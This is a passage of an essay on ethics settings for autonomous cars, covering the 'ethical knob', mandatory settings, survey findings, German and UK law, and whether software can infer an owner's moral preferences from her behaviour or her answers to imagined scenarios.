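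A programmer cannot claim merely to have failed to act, because writing software that keeps a car on course is as deliberate as writing software that makes it swerve. The programmer is also in no danger, and legal systems disagree about whether someone can plead necessity on behalf of others. Contissa and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction could justify programming a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger, even though a driver who did the same might escape punishment.

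The knob returns the decision to the person whose life is at risk. According to "The Ethical Knob", a passenger who chose the egoistic setting could plead necessity much as a driver could. Pedestrians or their families might still win compensation, and insurers would presumably charge more for egoistic settings. The manufacturer would be responsible if the knob allowed an illegal setting. When only other people are in danger, the car would minimise deaths whatever the setting.

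The appeal to necessity is doubtful, however. Contissa and colleagues acknowledge that the defence requires a present danger, and a passenger who sets the knob in her driveway faces none. They reply that her life is at stake when the accident happens and that she foresaw the possibility. But the programmer also foresaw it, and a driver is excused partly because he has no time to think, while the passenger had plenty of time to choose her setting.

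### The knob in an empty car

Once the owner steps out, the weight *x* applies to nobody, so the knob has almost no effect. The car should wreck itself rather than hit a pedestrian. On Contissa and colleagues' own analysis, the owner's setting is irrelevant if the car has to choose between two groups of people outside it. The owner can't plead necessity either, since she is in no danger.

An exception could arise if the knob also protected the owner's family, an extension that Contissa and colleagues mention. Suppose the empty car's brakes fail as it reaches the music school, and it must hit either the owner's daughter on the pavement or another child. Many parents would want the car to spare their own child, and few people would blame a parent at the wheel for steering that way. But the other child's parents would have good reason to object to a car that had been set months earlier to make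 that choice.

If the owner has chosen the altruistic setting and lends the car to a friend, the car could sacrifice him to follow her ethics. The argument for the knob depends on the passenger making the choice, so the car would have to ask the friend for his own setting or use an impartial one.

### The case for one setting

The ethicists Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2016 that the government should impose the same ethics setting on everyone. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes their rule: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They defend this rule as serving the owners' own interests. In their view, owners who choose freely end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone does worse than if all had cooperated.

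Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises a numerical example in which three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be the one riding alone. In an emergency, everyone in one of the cars must die, and either car's software may be the one that decides which. If both cars minimise deaths, the person riding alone dies. If both protect their own occupants, one person dies when the fuller car decides and two die when the other car does, for an average of 1.5 deaths.

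Gogoll and Müller imagine a traveller called Johanna choosing her setting. Their example lets us calculate her chance of dying in such an emergency under each combination of settings.

| | Everyone else's cars minimise deaths | Everyone else's cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna's car minimises deaths** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Johanna's car protects her** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Johanna's choice matters only if she is alone and her own car decides, which happens in one emergency out of six. In those cases the protective setting saves her, so it is better for her in both columns. Everyone else can reason the same way, and then they all face a risk of one half. Only a rule that binds everybody can keep the risk at one third.

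The argument is valid for the people in the example, but it depends on them not knowing who will ride alone. Someone who always drives alone and always meets fuller cars would die in every such emergency under the mandatory rule, but in only half of them if everybody protected themselves. She would need another reason to accept the rule, such as fairness or the fact that she sometimes walks. Pedestrians have a simpler reason to support it, because they have no setting of their own and are put at risk by everyone else's.

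When a car is empty, its owner has no life in it to protect, so this temptation disappears. A milder one remains in ordinary traffic, because a car that pushes into every gap gets home sooner as long as other cars give way. If every car does this, the junction jams, so here too the owners would all be better off with a common limit.

### What people say they want

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found signs of the same conflict between what people approve of and what they would buy. The paper, published in *Science* in 2016, used six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval of the sacrifice depended on how many pedestrians it would save, and in the second survey only 23% approved of it to save one.

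Participants were less willing to buy such a car themselves. In the third survey, they imagined being in the car with a relative and rated their likelihood of buying it on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that minimised deaths. Participants still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral. Other participants divided 100 points among different programs. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy themselves.

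Gogoll and Müller's remedy was also unpopular. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario, even when it would save ten people. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could put people off buying autonomous cars. If these cars are much safer than human drivers, the delay in adopting them could cause more deaths than the law prevents.

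That is a serious objection to a mandatory rule, but the evidence for it is weak. The participants earned 25 cents each and answered questions about a product they could not buy. The surveys also drew their attention to the sacrifice, whereas a car buyer would weigh the remote chance of such an accident against price, comfort and overall safety. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that attitudes to such a new issue may change.

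The scenarios also described deaths that were certain to happen. In a representative survey in Germany, Sebastian Krügel instead used interactive pictures of traffic in which manoeuvres changed the risks to different road users. Participants were willing to take on some risk to benefit others, which suggests that the conflict may be milder when the choice is between risks. If so, lawmakers could require cars to distribute risk fairly without putting buyers off.

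### Cars with no ethics setting

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He expects personal settings to be mostly selfish, and cites a poll in which 64% of participants would sacrifice a child to save themselves. A passenger who programs her car to do that uses other people merely as a means to her own survival, which Immanuel Kant's ethics forbids. He thinks a mandatory setting replaces the passenger's moral judgement with the state's and still uses people as means.

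More originally, he argues that utilitarians should also object to the mandatory setting. He compares it to a hospital that cuts up a healthy visitor to give organs to five dying patients. Most utilitarians condemn this, although it saves a net four lives, because people would become terrified of hospitals. Bracanović thinks people would similarly dread cars that might sacrifice anyone outnumbered at a crossing. He recommends cars with no rules for choosing one life over another, while accepting that a mandatory setting would save more lives.

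The comparison is unconvincing because the hospital visitor was safe until the doctors chose him, whereas a car chooses among people whom the emergency already threatens, at least when it can't tell in advance who will be hit. Bracanović says he does not try to answer the empirical question of whether people would live in dread. His alternative is also less neutral than it sounds, because a car that simply brakes in its lane protects the people beside the lane by leaving the risk with the people in it. As Krügel argues, autonomous vehicles distribute risk among road users all the time, and simple rules such as "hitting the brakes" don't avoid the ethical question.

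Etzioni and Etzioni would have the car choose at random in the rarest cases, with no-fault insurance to compensate anyone who gets hurt. This avoids favouring the owner, but it is hard to defend when the car could save five people instead of one.

### The law in 2026

Germany has gone furthest in writing such choices into law. Its 2021 act on autonomous driving, in Kirchmair's translation, requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life above everything else. If it must endanger one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. An ethics commission had recommended these principles in 2017 but could not agree on whether a car may kill one person to save several. The act doesn't settle that question either, and Kirchmair criticises this omission.

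For example, a Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of pedestrians' safety. The government responded with what became known as the "Mercedes rule". Under this rule, a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering other people must not treat those people's protection as less important. The rule is in the ordinance that fills in the details of the act, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which lawmakers last amended in May 2026.

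The Mercedes rule appears to forbid settings of *x* above 0.5 on the ethical knob. It does not forbid settings below 0.5, so an owner who wanted her car to favour pedestrians over herself might be free to choose one. Kirchmair argues that neither companies nor private individuals should choose the programming. He holds that they may decide about life and death only in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake, and that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges the state to protect life on the roads.

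The empty car on the dark road would face other limits in Germany. Level 4 vehicles may operate only in areas that the authorities have approved, according to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service. EU type approval, valid in every member state, covers at most 1,500 such vehicles in a small series. Each vehicle also needs a technical supervisor, who can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre from elsewhere. The supervisor must be a human, although Bitkom, the digital industry's association, asks lawmakers to let companies fill the role as well in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026). So when the owner is on a plane, the car can still contact the supervisor, who could decide whether it is safe to pull over for the motorist but would have no particular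 knowledge of what the owner thinks is right.

If the car injures someone, its registered keeper is liable even if they did nothing wrong, as with an ordinary car. The research service says this fully protects victims, but that it is still unclear how insurers and manufacturers will divide the cost. An owner could therefore be liable for a collision in which her ethics played no part.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles meant to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It contains no rule about choosing between lives. When nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government planned to have the whole system operating in the second half of 2027.

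The United Nations' vehicle rules, which many countries apply, also don't address whose life counts for more. UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It requires the car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one, but doesn't specify what happens if it can't. It also sets a minimum gap to the vehicle in front of 1.6 seconds at 60 kilometres an hour. An owner's setting could lengthen that gap but not shorten it, and other mixed choices should work the same way.

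### Driving styles

Drivers can already adjust how much risk their cars impose on others, although the control isn't called an ethics setting. Etzioni and Etzioni mention that Tesla lets owners choose how far their cars stay behind the car in front. At 100 kilometres an hour, a two-second gap is about 56 metres and a one-second gap about 28. The shorter gap leaves less room for error if the car ahead brakes, and the people in that car share the danger without having chosen it.

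Tesla's supervised driving software also has selectable driving styles. In October 2025 the company added one called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing "Hurry" style, and the American road safety regulator contacted Tesla about it. The same regulator had already set a limit on the software in early 2022, when Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because they could roll through some stop signs under software control.

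A driving style can shift risk onto other people without the car facing a dilemma. Bracanović quotes an example from a later article by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. Two companies sell cars that prevent 80% of road deaths. The remaining deaths are split equally between passengers and pedestrians with one company's cars, while nine pedestrians die for every passenger with the other's. Buyers would flock to the second company. Small differences in speed and distance could produce these results over millions of journeys, even if neither company programmed its cars to pick victims.

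A driver supervising the system can at least see what the chosen style does and take over. An owner may also forget to change a setting when the reason for it has passed. If she picks the fast style because she is late for a flight and leaves it on at the airport, the empty car would drive home fast. A sensible design would return an empty car to a cautious style unless there was a reason to rush. The child waiting after her music lesson might justify rushing, but a parking fee would not.

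### Most people keep the default

Many owners will never change the settings. Etzioni and Etzioni cite research on retirement saving, organ donation and consumer technology in which most people kept the default option, even when the choice was a simple yes or no. Whoever chooses the default will therefore make the decision for most cars.

This weakens the case for the knob. Contissa and colleagues want to move responsibility from the manufacturer to the user because the user chooses the setting. But if she left the knob at its factory setting, she may not have known it existed, and it would be strange for a court to treat that setting as her moral decision. The manufacturer could prevent this by making the car refuse to start until she had chosen, but a person who wants to drive home from the showroom will probably pick any setting just to get past the question.

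Defaults also make the prisoner's dilemma less severe in practice. Gogoll and Müller assume that people will switch to the selfish setting once they see it benefits them. If most people keep the default, an impartial one would give society much of the benefit of a mandatory rule without the compulsion that the survey participants disliked. A minority would still care enough to change it, many of them presumably to protect themselves, and they would still need a legal limit such as the Mercedes rule.

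When a choice is the owner's to make, such as whether to stop for the motorist, a default setting she never changed is almost no evidence of what she thinks. Asking her more questions would not help much, because people stop answering after a few. Etzioni and Etzioni conclude that settings can't cover most personal choices and propose an ethics bot, a program that would infer the owner's moral preferences from records of what she does.

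## Inferring ethical preferences from what the owner does

The ethics bot would first read many thousands of records of what one person has done, some public on the internet and others stored on her computer and other devices. It would work out her moral preferences from these records and then send instructions to her machines.

Etzioni and Etzioni imagine an owner who buys recycled paper, drives a Prius, prefers local food, never buys Styrofoam cups and gives money to the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. The bot would infer that she cares a lot about the environment. It would instruct her car to buy only environmentally friendly fuel, use the air conditioning only in hot weather and turn off the engine at stops. The car would need no ethical theory for this. Etzioni and Etzioni compare the bot to programs that learn shoppers' preferences to target advertising, and they call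 building it a research agenda because even programs that recommend films are still works in progress.

In this example the evidence and the instructions concern the same value. The list doesn't show whether the owner would want her car to stop for a stranded motorist. To work that out, the bot would need records of similar choices, such as giving lifts to strangers, or would have to assume that people who are generous in one way are generous in others.

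Etzioni and Etzioni give the Nest thermostat as a simple working example. More than a million people had used it by the time they wrote. It observes a household for a week to learn how warm people like their rooms. It then sets that temperature when its motion sensor detects that someone is in, and switches to an energy-saving mode when no one is. Etzioni and Etzioni count this as ethics because some people care more than others about saving energy.

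The learning thermostat is a limited precedent for inferring ethics from behavior. An owner may keep her house cool because she cares about the environment, can't afford the heating or likes a cold bedroom, and the thermostat works the same way whatever the reason. It also follows the household's preferences only while people are at home. When they leave, it applies the maker's rule, which is to save energy, so its behavior in the owner's absence isn't learned from her.

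### What the records give away

Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, came close to testing whether an ethics bot could learn its owner's ethics from behaviour. They paid 7,633 Americans to share a month of records, either of web browsing on a computer or of browsing and app use on a phone. Participants also completed questionnaires about five "moral foundations" (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. For each foundation and value, the researchers divided people into high and low scorers and trained a program to predict each person's group from the records.

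They measured success as the chance that the program ranks a random high scorer above a random low scorer, so guessing would get 50%. The program got between 58% (fairness) and 67% (purity) on the moral foundations, and around 60% on the basic values. It got 90% on gender, 74% on ethnicity, and 72% on whether someone was a parent. From a month of browsing, the program therefore predicted these demographic traits better than it predicted people's values.

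A real ethics bot might do better than this program. To protect privacy, the researchers kept only the names of websites, so they could see that someone had visited Wikipedia but not which article. They also suspect that people express their morals more clearly in what they write than in which sites they visit. A bot that read its owner's messages would have better evidence, but it would intrude further on the owner's privacy. The program also predicted answers to a questionnaire, which are easier to check than what someone would want done in a real situation, such as hearing a neighbour cry at night.

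Both the raw records and the preferences inferred from them can compromise the owner's privacy. Frequent use of a Bible app was one of the signs of a high purity score, so a file on someone's moral preferences can easily reveal her religion. The records also include information about other people, such as a friend who wrote to the owner about his debts and never agreed to have his messages used to train her car.

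Designers could keep the records on the owner's own devices and delete them once the bot has drawn its conclusions. That would limit the damage from a leak, but the owner could no longer check why the bot had judged her ungenerous. The method is also worst suited to people who care most about privacy, because they leave the fewest records and the bot could only learn how strongly they feel by reading things they would rather keep private.

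### From actions back to values

Etzioni and Etzioni don't explain how the bot would infer preferences from records. The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

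People don't always take the action they value most, so the technique needs a model of how values lead to actions. In a common model, known as noisy rationality, the more a person values an action, the more likely they are to take it. The probability of each action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. With two options, the probability of stopping for a motorist is 1/(1 + *e*^−*d*), where *d* is the value of stopping minus the value of driving on. If the two are equally good, the driver stops half the time. If stopping is better by 0.85, she stops 70% of the time, and if it is worse by 1.39, she stops 20% of the time.

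Bayes' rule uses this model in reverse to infer how probable each hypothesis is from the owner's actions. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed actions under that hypothesis, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose a car has recorded its owner coming across four stranded drivers and stopping for three of them. One hypothesis is that she is helpful and stops with probability 0.7. The other is that she usually keeps going and stops with probability 0.2. The car starts by treating these as equally likely. The first hypothesis gives her record a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.1029, and the second gives it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0064. The probability that she is helpful is now 0.1029/(0.1029 + 0.0064), or about 0.94. The probability that she would stop next time is 0.94 × 0.7 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.67. This calculation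 doesn't determine whether that is high enough for the car to act on.

The four observations seem very informative only because the car compared just two hypotheses. A third hypothesis is that the owner stops with probability 0.7 when somebody is watching and never when she is alone. Suppose she had a passenger on all four occasions, and the car initially assigns each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third.

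| Hypothesis | Chance of stopping when watched | Chance of stopping when alone | Probability of her record | Probability of the hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1029 | 0.485 |
| Usually keeps going | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0064 | 0.030 |
| Helpful only when watched | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1029 | 0.485 |

The first and third hypotheses are tied and would stay tied after a hundred more trips with a passenger, but they make opposite predictions about what she does alone. The estimated chance that she would stop when alone on a dark road falls from 0.67 to about 0.35, although her record has not changed.

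Observing a single trip she took alone would help a lot. If she stopped, the car could discard the third hypothesis, and if she drove past, the probability of that hypothesis would rise to about 0.74. But an owner who knows her car is recording her may never feel unwatched. Kalimeri and colleagues had the same worry about their participants, who knew someone was logging their browsing.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that even a perfect record of someone's choices reveals only differences in value. The owner who stops 70% of the time values stopping 0.85 more than driving on, but that could be because she enjoys helping or because she would feel guilty if she didn't. Her choices also depend on her beliefs and on how much she cares about the future. Someone who drives past may be indifferent to stranded motorists, or she may care about them but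 believe that many are robbers. An observer can work out what people believe if he already knows what they want, as when a player is serving to win a game, but when a driver encounters strangers on a dark road, the observer knows neither what she wants nor what she believes.

### Learning how much each value counts

Most everyday choices involve several values at once. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) infer a person's values in two steps. Their program first learns what each value means in a particular setting, using comparisons of how much better one course of action serves that value than another does. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much weight an individual gives each value. The researchers assume that everybody understands the values in roughly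 the same way and differs only in the weights.

They illustrate this with a driver choosing between two routes. The road through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability gives the city route a total of 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the highway, even though it is less efficient and efficiency matters more to her. A program that inferred her top priority from this choice alone would wrongly conclude that it was sustainability. Her choice shows only that she weights efficiency less than about 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability. It takes many choices between different pairs of routes to narrow that range.

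Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the program on two simulations. In one, firefighters balanced professionalism against "proximity", which meant saving as many lives as possible even at great risk to themselves. The program recovered the weights almost exactly. It also picked the simulated firefighter's preferred action sequence from random pairs more than 99% of the time.

The other simulation used part of Shanghai's road network and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program again predicted at least 95% of preferences correctly, but it sometimes got the weights wrong. One simulated driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the program inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads in the simulation also tended to save fuel, so both sets of weights led to nearly the same routes.

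This mistake does no harm as long as the car stays on similar roads. But in a city where the fastest roads burn the most fuel, the car would take slower routes to protect an environment its owner doesn't care about. The ethics bot has the same problem with the Prius, which both cuts carbon emissions and saves money.

The high accuracy is also due in large part to the set-up. The simulated people chose by the same kind of weighted sum that the program searched for, and other motives only broke ties. The program worked from their complete decision rules, whereas a real car would observe only a sample of what its owner does. The program also needed thousands of comparisons to learn what the values meant (10,000 pairs for each value in the firefighter case), and for real values, people would have to supply these comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results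 would carry over to real data.

For *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), Oliveira, Li and colleagues had 300 Americans play a video game in which two cooks make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. The participant controls the cook on the left, who has onions close at hand. The computer controls the cook on the right, who has to walk further for onions and calls for help. The participant can put an onion on a shared counter for the other cook, but this takes time they could spend earning points. In the first round, the 110 participants who described themselves as Latino shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and the 190 who described themselves as White shared 0.14. A later version of the paper appeared in PLOS ONE as *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025).

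Inverse reinforcement learning detected this difference. The program learned one reward function from each group's first-round play, and the Latino players' function gave sharing a higher value relative to cooking. This remained true in six new kitchen layouts, including some in which helping took more steps than cooking. The method appeals to an absent owner mainly because a machine that has learned her values can apply them in places where it has never seen her act.

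But the new layouts differed only in how far the cooks had to walk, a much smaller change than going from recycled paper to stranded motorists. The program also learned the average behaviour of each group, not the values of any one player. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing, so a car could infer very little about its owner from her group alone.

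### Preferences and irrationality

All these programs assume that people mostly do what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much depends on this assumption. They describe a person as having a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

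Suppose an owner has met three stranded motorists and driven past all of them. She may want to drive past and be good at getting what she wants, she may want to stop but always do the opposite of what she wants, or she may want nothing and just behave this way. All three explanations fit, and watching her for longer wouldn't eliminate any of them, because the theorem holds even for an observer who knows what she would do in every possible situation.

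Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour, as scientists do in other fields, doesn't reliably identify her values. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate each explanation. The absurd explanations are among the simplest, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, without proof, that a realistic account is longer because it must also specify which biases the person has and how strong they are. They do prove that reversing both her wants and her planner barely changes the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish her values from their exact opposite.

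Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think his hand is probably worse. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he will. Calling makes sense for either aim, even though the two are opposites. Most people would settle the question by watching how Alice behaves at other times, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this requires many assumptions about people.

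Such assumptions make the inference possible. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative because they concern which wants are plausible and what counts as reasonably rational, and because observation can't supply them. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. A designer could build in some of these, such as the assumption that people don't consistently do the opposite of what they want, or that most people would rather a stranger didn't freeze. The noisy model already assumes the first, which is why the calculation about the four stranded drivers gave a sensible answer.

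The theorem therefore means that the ethics bot can't infer its owner's values from her records alone, but it is no reason to give up on the bot. The bot's maker has to decide what counts as a mistake, which is partly a moral decision. A wrong decision can badly distort the inferred values. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that this can happen when the assumed link between what people want and what they do is inaccurate.

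Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a related result about a more ordinary kind of error. They consider someone who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from how each choice turns out, but who misperceives some of the outcomes. For example, 90% of a driver's encounters with stranded motorists might go well, but she mistakes a third of the good ones for bad ones, so she experiences only 60% of all her encounters as good. Her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of a driver who perceives outcomes accurately in a place where only 60% of encounters go well. An observer who sees only the two drivers' choices can never tell which of them is biased. A car with cameras might be able to tell, because it could also record how the encounters went.

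Biechy and colleagues found a way to detect one other bias, confirmation bias, in which people discount bad outcomes if they already expect good ones. The observer makes an option fail several times in a row. A biased person keeps choosing it after an unbiased one would have given up. The test would not expose the driver who mistakes good encounters for bad ones, since she already recognises failures. Few owners would also want their car to test them by arranging hostile encounters with other motorists.

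### Too few dilemmas

Another objection is that one person faces too few dilemmas for a machine to learn from. Etzioni and Etzioni say serious accidents are so rare that a car would have to follow a driver for "several lifetimes" to learn ethics by watching.

Researchers have tried to get round this by staging the accidents. *TrolleyMod v1.0* (2019) presented a driving simulator in which the car accelerates by itself, the driver can only swerve left or right, and invisible barriers can ensure that the car hits somebody. The software records who is hit. Its developers hoped that others would use such data to infer society's values and train cars to follow them, and they planned to add inverse reinforcement learning later. The paper contains no results from drivers. Etzioni and Etzioni point out that people in accidents may act on reflex because they have no time to think. The same problem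 applies to the simulator, so its records may be poor evidence of a driver's ethics.

The objection is less serious for everyday choices, which the owner also has time to think about. But even these may be too rare. A driver who comes across a stranded motorist twice a year would take two years to produce the four observations in the example, and she might have a passenger every time.

The bot could use evidence from other people to fill gaps in what it knows about its owner. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) proposes using people's choices to sort them into clusters that weigh values similarly. A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presents a method that also learns how to act on behalf of each cluster, although so far only in artificial test environments. A new owner would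 need to make only enough choices for the bot to place her in a cluster.

Pooling works, but it means the machine partly follows other people's ethics. Suppose that 80% of the people in an owner's cluster are the helpful type, who stop for a stranded motorist with probability 0.7, and the rest stop with probability 0.2. The car has seen the owner encounter one stranded motorist, and she drove past. If the car had started with even odds, it would now estimate a 27% chance that she is helpful. Starting from her cluster, it estimates 60%. Her only observed choice is evidence that she is not helpful, but the car still rates her as probably helpful because of how other people behave. This is statistically reasonable, and the cluster's influence would fade as the car saw more of her choices. But the argument for following the owner was that the choice is hers, and that argument doesn't apply to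 people who resemble her. The pooled estimate is best treated as a starting point that she can correct.

### What is common and what is right

Etzioni and Etzioni also object to pooling the behaviour of millions of drivers, because it would teach cars "not … what is ethical, but what is common". Cars would learn to speed, tailgate and perhaps even engage in road rage. Their own bot avoids the worst of this because it applies only to choices the law leaves open, though such choices can still harm people.

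The objection also applies to a single owner. Her records show what she usually does. Someone who buys the cheapest eggs every week may think she ought to buy free-range ones and feel bad about it each time. A bot that ordered her groceries would keep buying the cheap eggs and describe this as her ethical preference.

Supporters of the bot can reply that it was only supposed to discover what its owner thinks is right, not what is right. This is a good answer to the complaint that her ethics may be mistaken, but it doesn't help with the eggs, where the bot has got her own opinion wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is without a further assumption. Hume's argument doesn't rule out learning what the owner thinks she ought to do, because that is a fact about her. But the bot has records only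 of what she usually does, which is a different fact.

Predicting an owner's behavior more accurately can make a car a worse representative of her ethics. If she helps people only when watched, a car that predicted her perfectly would stop to help only when there were witnesses. Hardly anyone would defend that as a moral view, and she would probably be embarrassed to see it written down.

### Acting against one's own values

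Philosophers call it weakness of will when someone does one thing while believing they ought to do another. Occasional lapses would cause little trouble, since the noisy model treats them as chance. But people tend to fail in the same way repeatedly. An owner who means to help stranded motorists, but is exhausted every evening on the drive home, may pass nearly all of them, and a machine using the noisy model would conclude that she doesn't much care about helping.

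One remedy is to include the weakness in the model. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, whose programs infer a person's preferences along with particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, which makes people give too much weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose that stopping takes the owner 10 units of effort at once and brings her 15 units of satisfaction the next day, and that she divides each amount by one plus the number of days until it occurs. At the roadside, the effort counts as 10 and the satisfaction as 7.5, so she drives on. A week earlier, the effort would have counted as 10/8 = 1.25 and the satisfaction as 15/9 = 1.67, so she would have planned to stop.

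A program with data only on her driving would infer that the effort outweighed the satisfaction. If it also had a record of her signing up in advance to drive elderly neighbours to hospital, it could explain both choices with a single set of values and a strong bias towards the present. So the bot should look for decisions people make ahead of time, such as standing orders to charities, because these are less affected by temptation.

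The program still can't determine which of the two choices represents her ethics. Calling the roadside choice a lapse is another assumption that observation can't supply. It is often right, particularly if she regrets driving past. But people also make generous plans in comfort and find out on the road that they overlooked something, such as how frightening it is to stop for a stranger at night. And some people profess values they don't really intend to act on, in which case their behaviour is the better guide.

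If the owner drives past a broken-down car because she is tired or afraid, her own car has no reason to do the same when it is empty. But it does have a reason if she drives past because she thinks adults should arrange their own breakdown cover. The driving log would show the same entry in either case, and the easiest way to learn her motive is to ask her.

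## Learning from the owner's answers to imagined cases

An owner who seldom meets a stranded motorist could answer questions about twenty imagined ones at home in fifteen minutes. The questions can also cover situations she has never faced, such as a neighbour crying at the door at two in the morning, and situations that only happen without her, such as her car driving home empty.

The car can also use questions to separate motives that her driving record mixes together. It could describe a motorist waving on a dark road and ask what it should do with no one on board. It could then vary the case by putting her in the passenger seat, changing night to day, or having her daughter waiting alone on the pavement instead of indoors. If she wants the car to stop in every version except the one where she is on board at night, she probably drives past out of fear. Her answers may not match what she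 would do, but they are more direct evidence of what she thinks is right than her driving is.

### Scenarios with reasons

An owner whose answers are stored in an ethical profile could use it with a leased car or a hospital robot instead of answering the questions again. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues propose one of the most explicit designs for such a profile in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (2026). Their profile covers only soft ethics, and they expect fixed constraints to stop a machine from acting on an unlawful preference. Within those limits, the profile would serve people with opposite values equally well. They compare this to a free press, which they value regardless of what people publish.

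The profile represents each preference as a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile because it would break if it fell on a hard floor, even if it never falls. Similarly, a person can be helpful before she meets anyone who needs help, and a kind person can remain kind even if stress at work makes her snap at a colleague.

The scenarios come from a questionnaire of thirteen everyday situations that Alfieri and colleagues published in 2023. In one, the machine that manages the queue at a post office breaks down just as you are leaving. A messy line forms and a clerk starts writing numbered cards by hand. Do you stay and help? In another, ripe fruit hangs on the trees in a private park, the gate is open and nobody is around. Do you go in and take one?

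After answering yes or no, the respondent scores four possible justifications from 1 to 5: the consequences for others, the consequences for herself, social norms, and her own experience. The first two concern consequences and the last two concern rules, and each pair has one social and one personal justification. The four scores, in that order, form a vector.

The questionnaire's designer has already scored each option on the same four principles. In the fruit scenario, taking a fruit scores (1, 4, 1, 3) and staying out scores (5, 2, 5, 4). The designer also describes the setting with yes-or-no features, such as whether the property is private, whether anyone is watching and whether the gate is open.

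Suppose the owner says she would take a fruit and gives her reasons as the scores (1, 5, 1, 5), one for each principle. The program checks whether her scores resemble the designer's for that option. It takes the smaller of the two scores for each principle, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger scores.

| Principle | Designer's score for taking a fruit | Owner's score | Smaller | Larger |
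|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences for others | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consequences for me | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Social norms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Personal experience | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | | | 9 | 12 |

The similarity is 9/12, or 0.75. In this example, an answer counts as consistent if its similarity exceeds 0.7, so the program accepts this one. The profile now contains the rule that, in this setting and with these two options, the owner chooses the one scored (1, 4, 1, 3). If she had given the same reasons for staying out, the similarity would have been 0.4 and the program would have stored nothing.

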